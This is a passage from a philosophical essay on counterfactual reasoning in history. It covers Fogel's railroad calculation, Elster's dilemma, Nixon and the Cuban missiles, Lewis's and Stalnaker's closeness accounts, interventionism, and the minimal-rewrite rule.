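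But most of this grain could have gone by water. All the main Midwestern markets were on navigable waterways, and so were 39 of the 43 most important markets in the East and South, counting seven waterways that had fallen out of use. Railroads charged nearly four times as much per ton-mile as boats to carry wheat from Chicago to New York. Boats took longer routes, lost more cargo and could not run for about five months of the year, so Fogel added allowances for these costs.

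His 1964 book, *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, extended the calculation to shipments within regions and then, more roughly, to other freight. The table gives the main results. Its figures for farm goods come from a review by the economic historian Lance Davis, and its figure for all freight comes from Leunig's *Social savings* (2010).

| Freight | What replaces the railways | Loss as a share of 1890 GNP |
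|---|---|---|
| Farm goods between regions | Boats and wagons | 0.6% |
| Farm goods within regions | Boats and wagons | 2.8% or 2.1%, depending on the method |
| Farm goods within regions | Boats and wagons, with more canals and better roads | 1.2% or 1.0%, depending on the method |
| All freight, highest estimate | Boats and wagons | 4.7% |

Fogel planned the 37 extra canals, which totaled 5,000 miles, and studied the terrain along each route much as a canal engineer would have. Davis summarizes the book's conclusion as being that without railways, Americans would have reached the income per head of 1 January 1890 by 31 March of the same year.

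Fogel also suggested that without railways, people would have developed motor vehicles much sooner. According to National Review, he thought that cars and trucks could then have replaced horse-drawn wagons. The philosopher Jon Elster attacked this suggestion in *Logic and Society* (1978), and Tetlock and Belkin took their example of a self-defeating argument from him. They pointed out that a theory of innovation which implies that cars would have been invented fifty years early should also imply that railways would have been invented.

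Elster's objection is good, but Fogel's main calculation does not depend on motor vehicles. The table contains boats, wagons, canals and roads, all of which Americans already had or knew how to build. Motor vehicles would only have made the loss smaller than Fogel estimated. He understandably found the idea attractive, because anything better than a wagon would have reduced the largest part of the loss. Leunig reports that 85 per cent of the saving in the higher estimate came from replacing wagons.

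Some later writers have blurred this distinction. Lebow summarises Fogel as arguing that growth would have been only slightly slower *because* there would have been a strong incentive to invent the internal combustion engine sooner. This makes the motor vehicles sound like the reason for the result. Tetlock and Belkin more carefully say that Elster showed only that this supporting principle made no sense, not that Fogel was wrong. In his reply to Elster, *Counterfactuals and the new economic history* (1980), the economic historian Stanley Engerman found little disagreement in principle between Elster and many of the economic historians. He warned that broad philosophical questions could distract from what much of the controversy was about.

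The main calculation has a different cotenability problem. Fogel kept the shipments of 1890 as they were, although he knew that they would have changed. Without railways, farmers would have grown more grain in the East and South and less in the Midwest, and different cities would have become important markets. Keeping the shipments therefore fails Goodman's test. Fogel kept them because they made the calculation easier and because the error worked against his own conclusion. People forced to ship the same goods along the same routes lose more than people who can adapt, so the true loss on these shipments would have been smaller than his estimate. An analyst can sometimes keep a fact that the counterfactual would have changed, as long as she knows which way this distorts the answer.

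For other facts the direction is less clear. Fogel assumed that boats could have carried far more freight at 1890 rates. He pointed out that most waterways were underused, and expected a possible bottleneck only on the Erie Canal, which carried 3.2 million tons in a year and could carry 10 million. That seems reasonable for boats, but he also left the productivity of other industries unchanged. The economist Paul David objected that cheap transport lets firms grow and produce more cheaply, which could make the true benefit of railways up to ten times as large. Leunig calls David's claim very strong, since David named no industries where this had happened, but he accepts the principle and gives the example of Sears, a mail-order company whose catalogue had 786 pages by 1897. Sears depended on delivering goods quickly and reliably, which canals could not do. Fogel's 4.7 per cent is therefore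 an upper limit on what railways saved in freight costs, but not on their total benefit to the American economy.

### Elster's dilemma

Elster concluded from cases like this one that the theory behind a counterfactual must be "weak enough to admit the counterfactual assumption" but also strong enough to give a clear conclusion (quoted in Lebow). A theory that rules out very little allows the antecedent but also many different consequents, while a theory strong enough to pick out one consequent may also rule out the antecedent.

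If inventions depend mostly on luck and individual genius, America could easily have gone without railways, but we have no idea when it would have got cars. If inventions instead appear whenever people need them and have the necessary technology, the need for cheap transport might have produced early cars, but it would have produced railways too.

A theory can avoid the contradiction by treating the two inventions differently. For example, a railway company needs a continuous strip of land and usually needs a legislature's help to get it. If legislatures had refused that help, inventors might have turned to vehicles that could use ordinary roads. This theory would be consistent but hard to support, because it would have to show that the refusals could have lasted for decades and that early engines could have powered vehicles over American roads.

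Fogel's main calculation largely avoids the dilemma because it uses a theory about costs, not about invention. According to this theory, merchants choose the cheapest available route. That leaves open whether anyone builds railways, so the theory is consistent with the antecedent. It is also strong enough to estimate how much merchants would have paid for transport without railways.

### President Nixon and the missiles in Cuba

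Richard Nixon narrowly lost the 1960 presidential election to John F. Kennedy. Lebow considers the claim that if Nixon had won, he would have responded to the Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962 with an air strike rather than the blockade Kennedy chose. The claim sounds reasonable because Nixon was more hawkish than Kennedy and would not have had Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, to argue for restraint.

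For Nixon to make that decision, he has to have won the 1960 election. His victory is an enabling counterfactual, a further change we must suppose for the antecedent to be possible. But he would then also have been president in April 1961, when the invasion of Cuba by American-backed exiles began to fail at the Bay of Pigs. Lebow points out that Nixon might well have sent American forces to rescue the invasion, for the same reasons that make an air strike seem likely. If they had overthrown Fidel Castro, Khrushchev would have had no communist Cuba to send missiles to, so there would have been no missiles there for Nixon to bomb in 1962.

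This is Elster's dilemma again. A bold Nixon would have ordered the air strike, but he might also have acted in 1961, and then there might have been no missiles to strike in 1962. This does not prove the claim false, because Nixon could have held back in 1961 and acted in 1962. But a Nixon who held back once was probably more cautious than we first assumed.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose Nixon was equally likely to be a bold or a cautious president. A bold Nixon has an 80 per cent chance of invading in 1961 and, if he later faces missiles, a 90 per cent chance of bombing them. A cautious Nixon has a 20 per cent chance of invading and a 30 per cent chance of bombing. Suppose also that an invasion always removes Castro, so the missiles never come, and that without an invasion they always do. If we ignore what Nixon did in 1961, the chance that he bombs the missiles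 is 60 per cent, the average of 90 and 30. But he invades in half of the imagined histories. In the other half he is cautious four times out of five, so the chance that he bombs the missiles falls to 42 per cent. Across all the histories, the chance that he bombs them is only 21 per cent.

Lebow adds that Nixon's victory in the election might have required political changes at home and possibly abroad, which could have affected both American and Soviet policy. Nixon would also have appointed a different defence secretary, who would have chosen a different chairman of the joint chiefs of staff. That choice would have affected promotions further down, and individual officers influenced events during the crisis. Lebow therefore asks analysts to consider how each enabling counterfactual would affect the consequent. Levy similarly asks that the secondary counterfactuals in an argument be consistent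 with one another.

Sometimes a different antecedent avoids the problem. If we want to know what an air strike would have led to, we can suppose instead that the advisers who favoured a strike had persuaded Kennedy, which leaves the Bay of Pigs as it was and Castro in power. But we would not learn from this what would have happened under Nixon.

### Antecedents imposed from outside

The Finnish philosopher Veli Virmajoki thinks the cotenability criterion is too strict and that the antecedent is allowed to break one of the connecting principles. His example is a culture of bacteria that doubles every hour, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. If there had been 8,000 bacteria at the third count, there would have been 16,000 an hour later. Under the doubling rule, there could not have been 8,000 at that point, yet we use the same rule to work out what comes next.

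Virmajoki explains this by saying that we change the antecedent with a "surgical intervention" and keep our theories true. When we say that nobody would have been hurt if a car had hit a wall at 40 kilometres an hour instead of 100, we imagine that the driver chose to go more slowly and that the laws of physics stayed the same. Similarly, we can imagine that someone added bacteria to the culture.

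This reply works for the bacteria because the doubling rule does not depend on where they came from. One intervention is enough, since the extra bacteria then divide like the others and nothing pushes the number back towards 4,000.

In a less simple example, Virmajoki considers the claim that scientists would not have believed in atoms if Einstein had not explained Brownian motion, the jittery movement of tiny particles in a liquid. The connecting principle is that scientists believe in things that help to explain what they observe. This principle also gives them a reason to look for explanations, so if Einstein had not found this one, someone else might have. The physicist Marian Smoluchowski published a similar explanation in 1906, a year after Einstein's. The claim works only if nobody explained Brownian motion, and Virmajoki moves to that version when he defends it. But then a single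 intervention on Einstein is not enough, because we also have to keep preventing everyone else from finding the explanation.

Fogel's suggestion about motor vehicles also requires a lasting intervention of this kind. If we remove only the first railway companies, the demand for cheap transport will soon produce others. The contradiction Elster found disappears if we suppose that something prevented railways throughout the century, because Americans would still have needed cheap transport and would have had to look for other kinds. So Virmajoki's reply makes Fogel's suggestion coherent, but it gives us no reason to believe that engineers could have built useful motor vehicles fifty years early. Virmajoki calls cotenability a rather minimal requirement and says that connecting principles should also be credible.

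An intervention from outside also changes the question we are answering. We can put Nixon in the White House in October 1962 without asking how he got there, and leave Castro in power and the missiles in place. We can use what we know of Nixon's character and views to judge how he would have handled the missile crisis. But we can't use that judgment to say what would have happened if Nixon had won the 1960 election, because he would have had to deal with the Bay of Pigs first.

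## What does it mean for an imagined world to be closest to ours?

Goodman went fact by fact, trying to say which would still hold after an imagined change, but he could not do this without relying on other counterfactuals. Two American philosophers, Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, compared whole histories instead.

Stalnaker and Lewis called these histories possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone, in every detail, from the beginning of time to the end. Our own history is one of them. In another, the archduke's driver at Sarajevo keeps to the planned route. There are countless worlds like that, differing in other details such as the weather in Peru. Most of them don't help us work out what would have happened at Sarajevo, so Stalnaker and Lewis considered only the ones closest to the actual world, though it is hard to say what "closest" means.

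### Stalnaker's rule and Lewis's

Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, began with a true-or-false item from an imaginary opinion survey: if the Chinese enter the Vietnam War, the United States will use nuclear weapons. Being sure that the Chinese will stay out isn't enough reason to answer "true". A respondent can also answer "true" without seeing any connection between the two events, since she may expect the Americans to use the weapons whatever China does. Following a suggestion by Frank Ramsey, Stalnaker said that she should add Chinese entry to her beliefs, adjust her other beliefs to remove any contradiction, and see whether she now expects the United States to use nuclear weapons.

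This tests what a person believes. To say when a conditional is true, Stalnaker replaced the adjusted beliefs with a possible world in which the antecedent holds and which otherwise "differs minimally from the actual world". In symbols:

A > C is true at w when C is true at f(A, w).

Here w is the world we start from, and f is a function that picks the closest world to w in which A is true. If A is already true at w, f picks w itself.

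Lewis doubted that there is always exactly one closest world. If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, would they both have been French or both Italian? A historian meets the same problem when she asks who would have led the Soviet Union in 1985 if Gorbachev had not. Grishin and Romanov may be equally close. Lewis's condition, from 1973, allows for ties:

The counterfactual "if A were true, C would be true", written A □→ C, is true at a world w when some world where A and C are both true is closer to w than any world where A is true and C is false.

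(If A is impossible, he counted the conditional as true by default.)

Suppose only two kinds of world matter to the claim that the archduke would have lived if his driver had kept to the route. In the first, Princip never gets a chance to shoot and the archduke goes home. In the second, another conspirator works up the courage and kills him further along the route. If the first kind is closer, because it needs one change and the second needs two, the claim is true under both Stalnaker's rule and Lewis's. If the two are equally close, Stalnaker's function still has to select one, but under Lewis's rule "he would have lived" and "he would have died" are both false.

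This affects what a critic must show to rebut a counterfactual claim. In Stalnaker's system, denying that Gore would have invaded Iraq means asserting that he would not have. In Lewis's, a critic can refute the claim that Gore would have invaded without showing that he would have stayed out. As Alan Hájek recounts in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025), Stalnaker later moved closer to Lewis by treating such ties as indeterminate.

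The two agree that chaining true counterfactuals together can produce a false one. Stalnaker's example is J. Edgar Hoover, the fiercely anti-communist director of the FBI. If Hoover had been born a Russian, he would have been a communist, and if he had been a communist, he would have been a traitor. It does not follow that if he had been born a Russian, he would have been a traitor, because the second statement is about a Hoover who is still American.

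Hanson's chain from Themistocles to Salamis to the lost war has the same form. The closest world in which the Greeks lose the battle may be one where Themistocles is present but unlucky. Without him, the Greeks might have planned a different war from the start. To make the chain valid, Hanson would have to ask in the second step what follows if the Greeks have no Themistocles *and* lose at Salamis.

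### Nixon and the button

Neither rule includes a way to measure closeness. Lewis thought this was right, because we judge closeness differently in different conversations. Depending on the conversation, it can be right to say that if Caesar had commanded in Korea, he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults, but not both at once.

The philosopher Kit Fine found a case where judging closeness by overall similarity gives the wrong answer. Most people would accept that if Richard Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. But there has been no nuclear war, so a world where Nixon presses the button and the signal fails is far more like ours than one where the missiles launch. The closest world therefore seems to be the one where the signal fails, which would make the counterfactual false.

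Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, replied that counterfactuals are not governed by the kind of similarity that strikes us at first glance. He supposed that the button and everything connected to it worked perfectly, and that the laws of nature are deterministic, so that two worlds which obey them perfectly are either exactly alike at all times or never exactly alike. Nixon can then press the button only if the past was different all the way back or if something briefly broke the actual laws, which Lewis called a miracle. He compared four worlds in which Nixon presses the button.

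| World | What happens | Breaches of our laws | Exact match with our history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few extra neurons fire, Nixon presses the button, war follows | One small | Until shortly before he presses |
| 2 | Nixon presses the button as the lawful result of a different past | None | Never |
| 3 | As in world 1, but the signal vanishes in the wire | Two small | Until shortly before he presses |
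| 4 | As in world 3, but every trace of what he did vanishes too | One small, one enormous | At all times except a brief interval |

World 3 is the one Fine proposed. After the two worlds diverge, it still resembles ours but never matches it exactly again. Nixon's fingerprints are on the button, his gin bottle is emptier, and the click of the button is recorded on tape. His memoirs may also be more sanctimonious, which could affect what a few of his readers do.

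World 1 is the one that fits our judgment about the button, so Lewis looked for a measure that would make it the closest. He arrived at four priorities, in order of importance:

1. Avoid large, widespread and varied breaches of law.
2. Maximise the stretch of time and space in which the worlds match exactly.
3. Avoid even small, local breaches of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters we care about greatly.

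The first priority rules out world 4, because wiping the tape, the fingerprints and the memories takes many separate miracles. The second rules out world 2. Worlds 1 and 3 match ours for the same length of time, so the third priority decides between them. It favors world 1, which needs one small miracle, while world 3 needs two. World 3 does better than world 1 only on the fourth priority.

Lewis's miracles differ from historians' miracle counterfactuals, although Levy cites Lewis's 1973 book for the term. Lewis's small miracle is a technical device for getting from actual history to an antecedent that may be quite ordinary. For example, if a few neurons in the driver's brain had fired differently, he would not have taken the wrong turn at Sarajevo.

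### A late divergence and a free aftermath

The second priority gives a historian reason to choose a late point of divergence, because an imagined history is closer to the real one the longer the two match. The first priority limits how late that point can be, because the change must not require a large upheaval. A historian following both would choose the latest moment at which something small and local could have brought the antecedent about. For an American air strike on Cuba in 1962, that moment might fall within the crisis itself, when Kennedy's advisers were arguing over what to do. For a democratic Soviet Union in 1945, it would have to be decades earlier, and the historian could no longer assume that anything in between would still have happened.

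Some departure from actual history just before the antecedent is unavoidable. Lewis imagined a match that lies a foot from the striking surface until the moment someone strikes it, and so would have to cross that foot instantly. He therefore allowed a short transition period in which the imagined history diverges smoothly from the actual one. Likewise, a history in which Kennedy changes his mind needs a conversation or two beforehand.

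Lewis's usual reading of a counterfactual also keeps the earlier past fixed. He contrasted it with "backtracking", in which we reason from the antecedent to what must have come before. In his example, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still angry. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and then Jack would help. Lewis accepted both lines of reasoning as long as nobody mixes them. Lebow backtracks when he asks what medieval rulers would have had to believe before they could impose quarantines during the Black Death, but asking how many lives those quarantines would have saved does not involve backtracking.

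The fourth priority matters most for the years after the change. Suppose someone argues that if Franz Ferdinand had lived, some other crisis would have brought about a great war anyway, because a history with a great war in it is more like ours. On Lewis's account, that similarity is no reason to believe it. They would need to point to causes, such as alliances and mobilisation plans, that would have made a later crisis just as dangerous. Anyone proposing a redirecting counterfactual likewise has to show what would have pushed history back to its old course.

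Lewis's account of closeness also removes an ambiguity in the minimal-rewrite rule. Because the First World War is so well established, a careless reader could take the rule as a reason to keep it. If Lewis is right, the rule applies only to facts up to the point of divergence.

Lewis was less sure about the fourth priority than about the others. He left open whether approximate similarity should count for little or for nothing, since "different cases come out differently", and he wanted to know why. A second weakness is that the measure favours a shared past only because rejoining a history exactly takes a much bigger miracle than leaving it, as none of the four priorities mentions past or future. Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argued that this asymmetry fails in many ordinary cases involving irreversible physical processes.

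A historian can avoid the second problem by using a simpler method, which Lewis considered first. The historian keeps the actual past until shortly before the antecedent, changes no more than the antecedent requires, and lets later events follow the actual laws. Lewis rejected this method as a general theory because it rules out time travel in advance and can't handle suppositions about no particular date, such as "if kangaroos had no tails", but historians seldom need to consider either.

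### "Would", "might" and "would probably"

These accounts don't give historians a way to find out what would have happened. Stalnaker separated the logic of conditionals from the question of how we can have evidence about unrealised possibilities. Lewis began with counterfactuals whose truth we already know, such as the one about the button, and worked out from them what closeness must be. We therefore cannot use closeness to discover whether Gore would have invaded Iraq. Both sides in that dispute could accept the same divergence in Florida at the same moment and still disagree about what would have followed.

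In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, the philosopher Alan Hájek imagines a coin that nobody ever tosses, and supposes that how it would land is a matter of real chance. He argues that "If someone had tossed it, it would have landed heads" is false, because it might have landed tails.

Hájek argues that a high chance of an outcome is never enough to make it true that the outcome would happen. Suppose a coin has only a one in a million chance of landing tails, and someone concludes that it would land heads if tossed. She must say the same about every toss in an imagined series of 100 million, which implies that all of them would land heads. But the chance of that is about 4 in 10⁴⁴, and we should expect around a hundred tails. Because at least one tails is almost certain, her principle also implies that the series would *not* be all heads, which contradicts her earlier conclusion.

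Alan Hájek counts most everyday counterfactuals as false, including "if I were to jump, I would come down", because modern physics gives almost everything some chance of turning out differently. He allows that such claims are still fine to assert, though not strictly true.

The argument does not depend on quantum physics. In his 2025 article, Hájek quotes the philosopher Dorothy Edgington, who observed that ordinary antecedents are too unspecific to feed into exact laws. "If Princip had missed" leaves open how far he missed by and where the bullet went. Even if the laws are deterministic, different ways of missing could lead to different outcomes.

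One reply is that freak outcomes happen only in distant worlds, so we may ignore them. Hájek answers that this amounts to denying that such outcomes might happen, and nobody has shown that they couldn't. The reply also works better for jumping than for politics. If Franz Ferdinand had gone home safely, a European war in the next few years would not have been a freak outcome.

Historians can easily concede most of this by writing "would probably" or "might", and Weber already treated his judgments as matters of degree. But the concession weakens arguments that combine several conclusions. If ten things would each have followed from a change, all ten would have followed, but if each would only probably have followed, the chance of all ten can be small, as with the steps from Mozart to a century without world wars. Someone who writes "would" throughout a long counterfactual story hides this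 drop in probability from the reader, and perhaps from herself.

Hájek also objects to similarity itself, because the most similar world may be improbable. George W. Bush's official margin in Florida in 2000 was 537 votes. If closeness meant staying as near as possible to the real count, it would be true that if Gore had won Florida, he would have won it by a single vote. That margin is absurdly specific and much less likely than some larger one. A president who won by one vote would also have taken office in a weaker position. Lewis's fourth priority helps a little, since a vote total near the real one is only an approximate similarity.

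Hájek would drop closeness and ask how likely the consequent is, given the antecedent. In the strict form of this idea, given in the paper *unspecific antecedents*, "if A, would C" is true when Chₜ(C | A) = 1, where Chₜ is the chance at the time t when the histories fork. A historian will hardly ever find a chance of 1, but she can use the same question to argue that the consequent would have been "likely" or "about even".

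### Changing one thing from outside

A different tradition, which includes the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward, starts from experiments. They treat a cause as something we could in principle use to change its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes their central notion, the intervention, as a "surgical" change in one thing, made so that anything else changes only as a result.

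The standard illustration is a barometer. A fall in air pressure (Z) causes both a low reading (X) and a storm (Y). Write 1 if each happens and 0 if it does not, and the system is:

X = Z
Y = Z

The pressure fell, so all three variables are 1. To work out what would have happened if the barometer had not shown a low reading, an interventionist sets X to 0 and crosses out the first equation, because something else now controls the needle. The second equation stays, so Z is still 1 and the storm still comes. Someone who kept the first equation would be backtracking, and would conclude that the pressure had not fallen and that there would have been no storm.

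The intervention must affect the outcome only through the thing it is meant to change, but no human has to carry it out or even be able to. A drug trial goes wrong if patients recover because someone is looking after them, whatever the pill contains. Similarly, a historian who wants to know how much Gorbachev mattered should not imagine a hardline coup removing him, since the coup would itself change Soviet policy. An illness in 1984 would remove him with far fewer other effects.

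The idea of an intervention also explains some of historians' habits. *Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule*, a post on the philosophy blog Extinct, suggests that the minimal-rewrite rule keeps historians away from systems that are not "modular". In a modular system, we can change one part and leave the workings of the others intact. We can do this with a driver's wrong turn, but it is much harder with the Soviet constitution, because it partly shaped how the economy, the army and the party worked.

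The sociologist Tay Jeong applies the framework to historical writing in *When to Use Counterfactuals in Causal Historiography* (2025), treating causal claims in history as claims about how one variable depends on another. Since a variable has several possible values, a causal claim always involves a comparison, which historians often leave unstated. Jeong identifies two situations where counterfactuals are especially useful, but does not recommend them for every purpose.

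We can't say whether Kennedy's blockade of Cuba kept the peace without specifying what we are comparing it with. The blockade looks like a cause of peace if the alternative is an air strike, but it may look like a cause of danger if the alternative is a quiet diplomatic protest. When one event pre-empts another, as the blockade pre-empted an air strike, it is tempting to treat the pre-empted event as the natural comparison.

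Our intuitions about causes get confused when two or more antecedents seem to have played the same role. Jeong proposes a sequence of counterfactual tests for these cases. The simplest would remove one antecedent, then the other, then both. If two crises in 1914 had each been enough to start a war, removing either one alone would not have prevented the war, and a historian who stopped there would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

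### Where the two accounts disagree

For a single accident, such as the wrong turn at Sarajevo, Lewis and the interventionists both advise changing the accident, keeping everything before it, and following the consequences. Their advice differs when the antecedent has many parts.

Suppose a failed harvest set off bread riots in forty towns and, separately, emptied the royal treasury by reducing tax receipts. The treasury would clearly still have been empty without the riots. But preventing the riots while leaving the harvest alone takes forty small miracles scattered across the country, which add up to a large one. Lewis's first priority is to avoid large miracles, so it favors a world where one small change in the weather saves the harvest. The treasury is full in that world, which wrongly makes the riots look like the cause of the shortage. An interventionist stops each riot separately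 and leaves the harvest as it was, so the treasury is still empty.

The structure comes from Woodward. Glynn (2013), in *Of Miracles and Interventions*, accepts that it defeats Lewis's priorities but thinks an account based on miracles can still work. In an earlier draft, Glynn suggests stipulating that a separate small miracle removes each event. Woodward replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account* (2023) that it is unclear how we would know where to put the miracles without causal information. Woodward seems right about historical practice, whatever the answer in metaphysics. We knew to leave the harvest alone only because we already knew that the riots had not emptied the treasury. The interventionist method therefore cannot help historians who disagree about whether the riots emptied it.

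The accounts also differ over later events that the change did not affect. If Eisenhower had postponed the Normandy landings to the next suitable tides, around 19 June 1944, they would have run into a severe storm. Historians keep the storm without hesitation. Causal accounts justify this because they hold fixed whatever the change does not influence, as Gallow (2022) explains in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*. On Lewis's account, the fact that the storm actually happened counts for little or nothing, because it came after the divergence. The storm has to follow again from the shared past and the laws, and it might not if chance had any part in the weather.

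Lewis's priorities and the interventionist method differ most sharply over Nixon in October 1962. Making him president overnight would take an enormous miracle, because millions of people's memories and two years of official records would have to change. The latest small change that would make him president is a shift of votes in November 1960, so a historian following Lewis has to start at the election and work forward through the Bay of Pigs. An interventionist can set the president in October 1962 to "Nixon" directly, but she has to specify what else changes, since Nixon advised by McNamara is a different case from Nixon with his own defence secretary. Her method suits a historian asking how much Kennedy's own judgment mattered once the missiles had arrived, while Lewis's suits one studying what depended on the 1960 election.

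## How do historians judge whether a change to the past is small?

Lewis ranked whole worlds partly by the breaches of natural law they would need. A historian choosing an antecedent cannot count such breaches, so she has to judge from what she knows of the period whether a change is small. "Small" can mean that the change alters few established facts, which is how Tetlock and Belkin worded the minimal-rewrite rule. It can also mean that the change is physically slight, that it was probable beforehand, or that it would involve few other changes, including any earlier ones needed to bring it about.

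These measures often agree. To study Ronald Reagan's part in ending the Cold War, Lebow would rather suppose that John Hinckley's bullet had lodged a few millimetres closer to a vital organ in 1981 than invent a long story in which Reagan loses the 1980 election. Moving the bullet requires fewer changes, is physically smaller, and is probably more likely. But the measures can disagree, as rough judgments about other examples show.

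| Antecedent | Facts altered | Physical size | Probability beforehand | What else it disturbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The archduke's car stays on the intended route | One | Tiny | High | Very little that day |
| The winds favour the Spanish Armada | One or two | Enormous | Fair | Little before the fleets meet |
| Cleopatra has an ugly nose | One | Tiny | Hard to say | Her whole adult life |
| Nixon wins in 1960 | A small share of the votes | Small | About even | Nearly two years of policy before the missile crisis |
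| The Soviet Union is a democracy by 1945 | A great many | Enormous | Very low | Most of Soviet history |

Historians don't treat physical size as important for its own sake. Levy accepts natural events such as the winds as small rewrites, while Lebow rejects a change to Cleopatra's nose, which is physically smaller. The nose example comes from Pascal, who suggested that Roman history might have been different if Antony had not fallen for Cleopatra. Lebow objects that the change is contrived, since there is no particular reason why Cleopatra should have been less attractive and no clear way to bring it about. He doesn't object to a trivial change having large effects. A less attractive Cleopatra might also have failed to win over Julius Caesar, years before her affair with Antony.

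A change that alters fewer facts can also be less probable. In Hájek's example, a one-vote win for Gore in Florida requires fewer altered ballots than a win by several hundred, but it is less likely. A Nixon victory in 1960 is a small change by every measure except its consequences. It would have needed few additional votes and was about as likely as his defeat, but it could have removed Castro before there were any missiles in Cuba.

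### The accidents at Sarajevo

Levy calls Franz Ferdinand's survival an excellent example of a minimal rewrite, because so many accidents led to his death. In Lebow's account, an accomplice of Princip's attacked the archduke and his wife on their way to the city hall and missed. Princip had just come out of a bar, lamenting the failure, when the archduke's car stopped in front of him because the leading cars had taken a wrong turn and needed room to back up. He fired two shots at point-blank range. Officials could also have prevented the murder by halting the procession after the first attack.

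Levy concludes from this case that a rewrite is better the more probable its antecedent was beforehand and the less probable the actual event was. He considers a failed attempt at Sarajevo undoubtedly more likely than a successful one, so supposing that it failed makes history more ordinary.

The two halves of the corollary are equivalent when the antecedent is simply that the event did not happen, because the probabilities of the event happening and not happening add up to one. They can differ when the antecedent is more specific. For example, the archduke's murder may have been unlikely, but it was also unlikely that he would catch a cold that week and stay at home.

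How probable a change was beforehand also depends on the moment from which it is judged. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first attack had a 30 per cent chance of killing the archduke. If it failed, the cars had a 10 per cent chance of taking the wrong turn. If they did, there was a 20 per cent chance that his car would stop beside Princip, who then had a 70 per cent chance of killing him. That morning, the archduke's chance of being killed was about 31 per cent. It fell to 1.4 per cent after the first attack failed, then rose to 70 per cent once the car had stopped. By Levy's corollary, the best moment to change history is therefore between the failed attack and the wrong turn. If a historian instead changes events once Princip has raised his pistol, the physical change is smaller but less probable.

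A list of accidents can also make an event look less likely than it was. The exact sequence that killed the archduke, including the wrong turn, had about a 1 per cent chance of happening that morning. His overall risk of being killed was about thirty times higher, because more than one assassin was waiting for him and he could have died in the first attack.

### Which survival?

Levy's point that the archduke could be saved in several ways also matters when choosing the smallest change. If the driver keeps to the route, Austria-Hungary still has a failed attack to complain about. Removing the plot leaves no grievance from that day but is a larger change, because the historian must explain why the conspirators never came together.

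Which change is best depends on the question. To learn what the archduke's death added to the crisis, a historian should keep the plot and let it fail. Learning what the conspiracy added requires removing it, even though that changes more of the past.

Virmajoki (2024), in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals*, applies his idea of a surgical intervention to the astronomer Arthur Eddington's 1919 observation of starlight bending around the sun, as Einstein had predicted. To ask what would have happened without that observation, we can suppose that clouds hid the stars. We don't need to work out the most plausible way for Eddington to have failed. Virmajoki argues that doing so would answer a different question, about the effects of whatever made him fail.

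He quotes the philosopher Martin Bunzl, who wrote that plausibility "doesn't really matter" when the aim is to find out what an event changed. That seems right. An engineer can work out what a pillar was holding up without asking how likely it was to be missing. But historians also ask whether events could easily have gone another way, which is a question about probability. Imagining an implausible way for the archduke to survive can show that his death mattered, but not that he nearly survived. Levy's corollary is therefore most useful for judging contingency. For judging causes, it matters more that the change disturbs little else.

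### Structures and equilibria

Every change to a society spreads, but some changes spread much less than others at first. Levy makes the first point by quoting the ecologist Garrett Hardin: "We can never do merely one thing." A death in office or a close election can replace a leader while leaving the economy, the constitution and the balance of power as they were. Elizabeth Saunders, for example, treats Lyndon Johnson's succession to Kennedy in 1963 as changing how the president saw foreign threats but few other causes.

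Structural antecedents, such as a different political system, culture or distribution of wealth, usually don't count as small changes because these structures develop gradually. Lebow thinks making Russia a democracy after 1918 would probably mean transforming its economic development, class structure and ideology, and perhaps changing the results of its earlier wars. Any of these changes could have altered its foreign policy, whether or not it held elections.

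Lebow and Levy each allow a partial exception. Lebow accepts that a small change might alter a structure if it came early enough and its effects accumulated, but the historian would then have to defend a long chain of steps. Levy accepts the democratic Soviet Union as a miracle counterfactual for exploring a theory, such as the claim that a world with two dominant powers is inherently unstable.

Game theorists use a different test for which changes to the past are acceptable. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only his own. Levy, drawing on chapters by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Barry Weingast in the 1996 volume, explains that a choice outside any equilibrium is not a minimal rewrite, because the player had good reason not to make it. But many games have more than one equilibrium, and supposing that the players had reached a different one does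 count as a minimal rewrite.

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to mobilise their armies. The table gives invented payoffs, with A's first.

| | B waits | B mobilises |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A mobilises | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both states mobilise, each gets 1, and either would get 0 by waiting alone. If both wait, each gets 3, and either would get only 2 by mobilising alone. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria. Now suppose that both states did mobilise. "What if A had waited?" changes one decision, but it fails the test because A would have left itself exposed. "What if both had waited?" changes two decisions and passes. A historian who only counted altered facts would choose the first question.

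Levy says that this kind of switch is acceptable because it leaves no player worse off. That is true in this example but not in every game, because an equilibrium guarantees only that no player gains by changing strategy alone. When two allies want to coordinate but prefer different plans, switching from one plan to the other makes one of them worse off.

For games in which players move in turn, Levy uses a stricter standard called subgame-perfect equilibrium, which excludes threats that a player would not carry out. In these games, the choices that players reject still help explain what happened. If A kept the peace because B would have fought back, the war that A avoided is part of the reason for the peace. The model specifies what would have followed an attack by A, but an attack would not be a small change, because A had good reason not to attack.

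To apply the test to a real crisis, historians have to know what the leaders wanted, which is often what they are arguing about. They also can't use it to judge accidents such as a wrong turn, because nobody chose them as part of a strategy. Even for mobilisation, a historian would have to explain why each state came to expect the other to wait.

### Necessary conditions and possible cases

The social scientists Mahoney and Barrenechea (2019), in *The logic of counterfactual analysis in case-study explanation*, connect the minimal-rewrite rule to set theory. They distinguish four kinds of counterfactual according to the kind of cause that the analyst changes. Two of the kinds change necessary and sufficient conditions. The other two change conditions with less familiar names:

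- An INUS condition is a needed part of a combination that is enough for the outcome, although other combinations would also be enough.
- A SUIN condition is one of several things that could each supply something the outcome requires.

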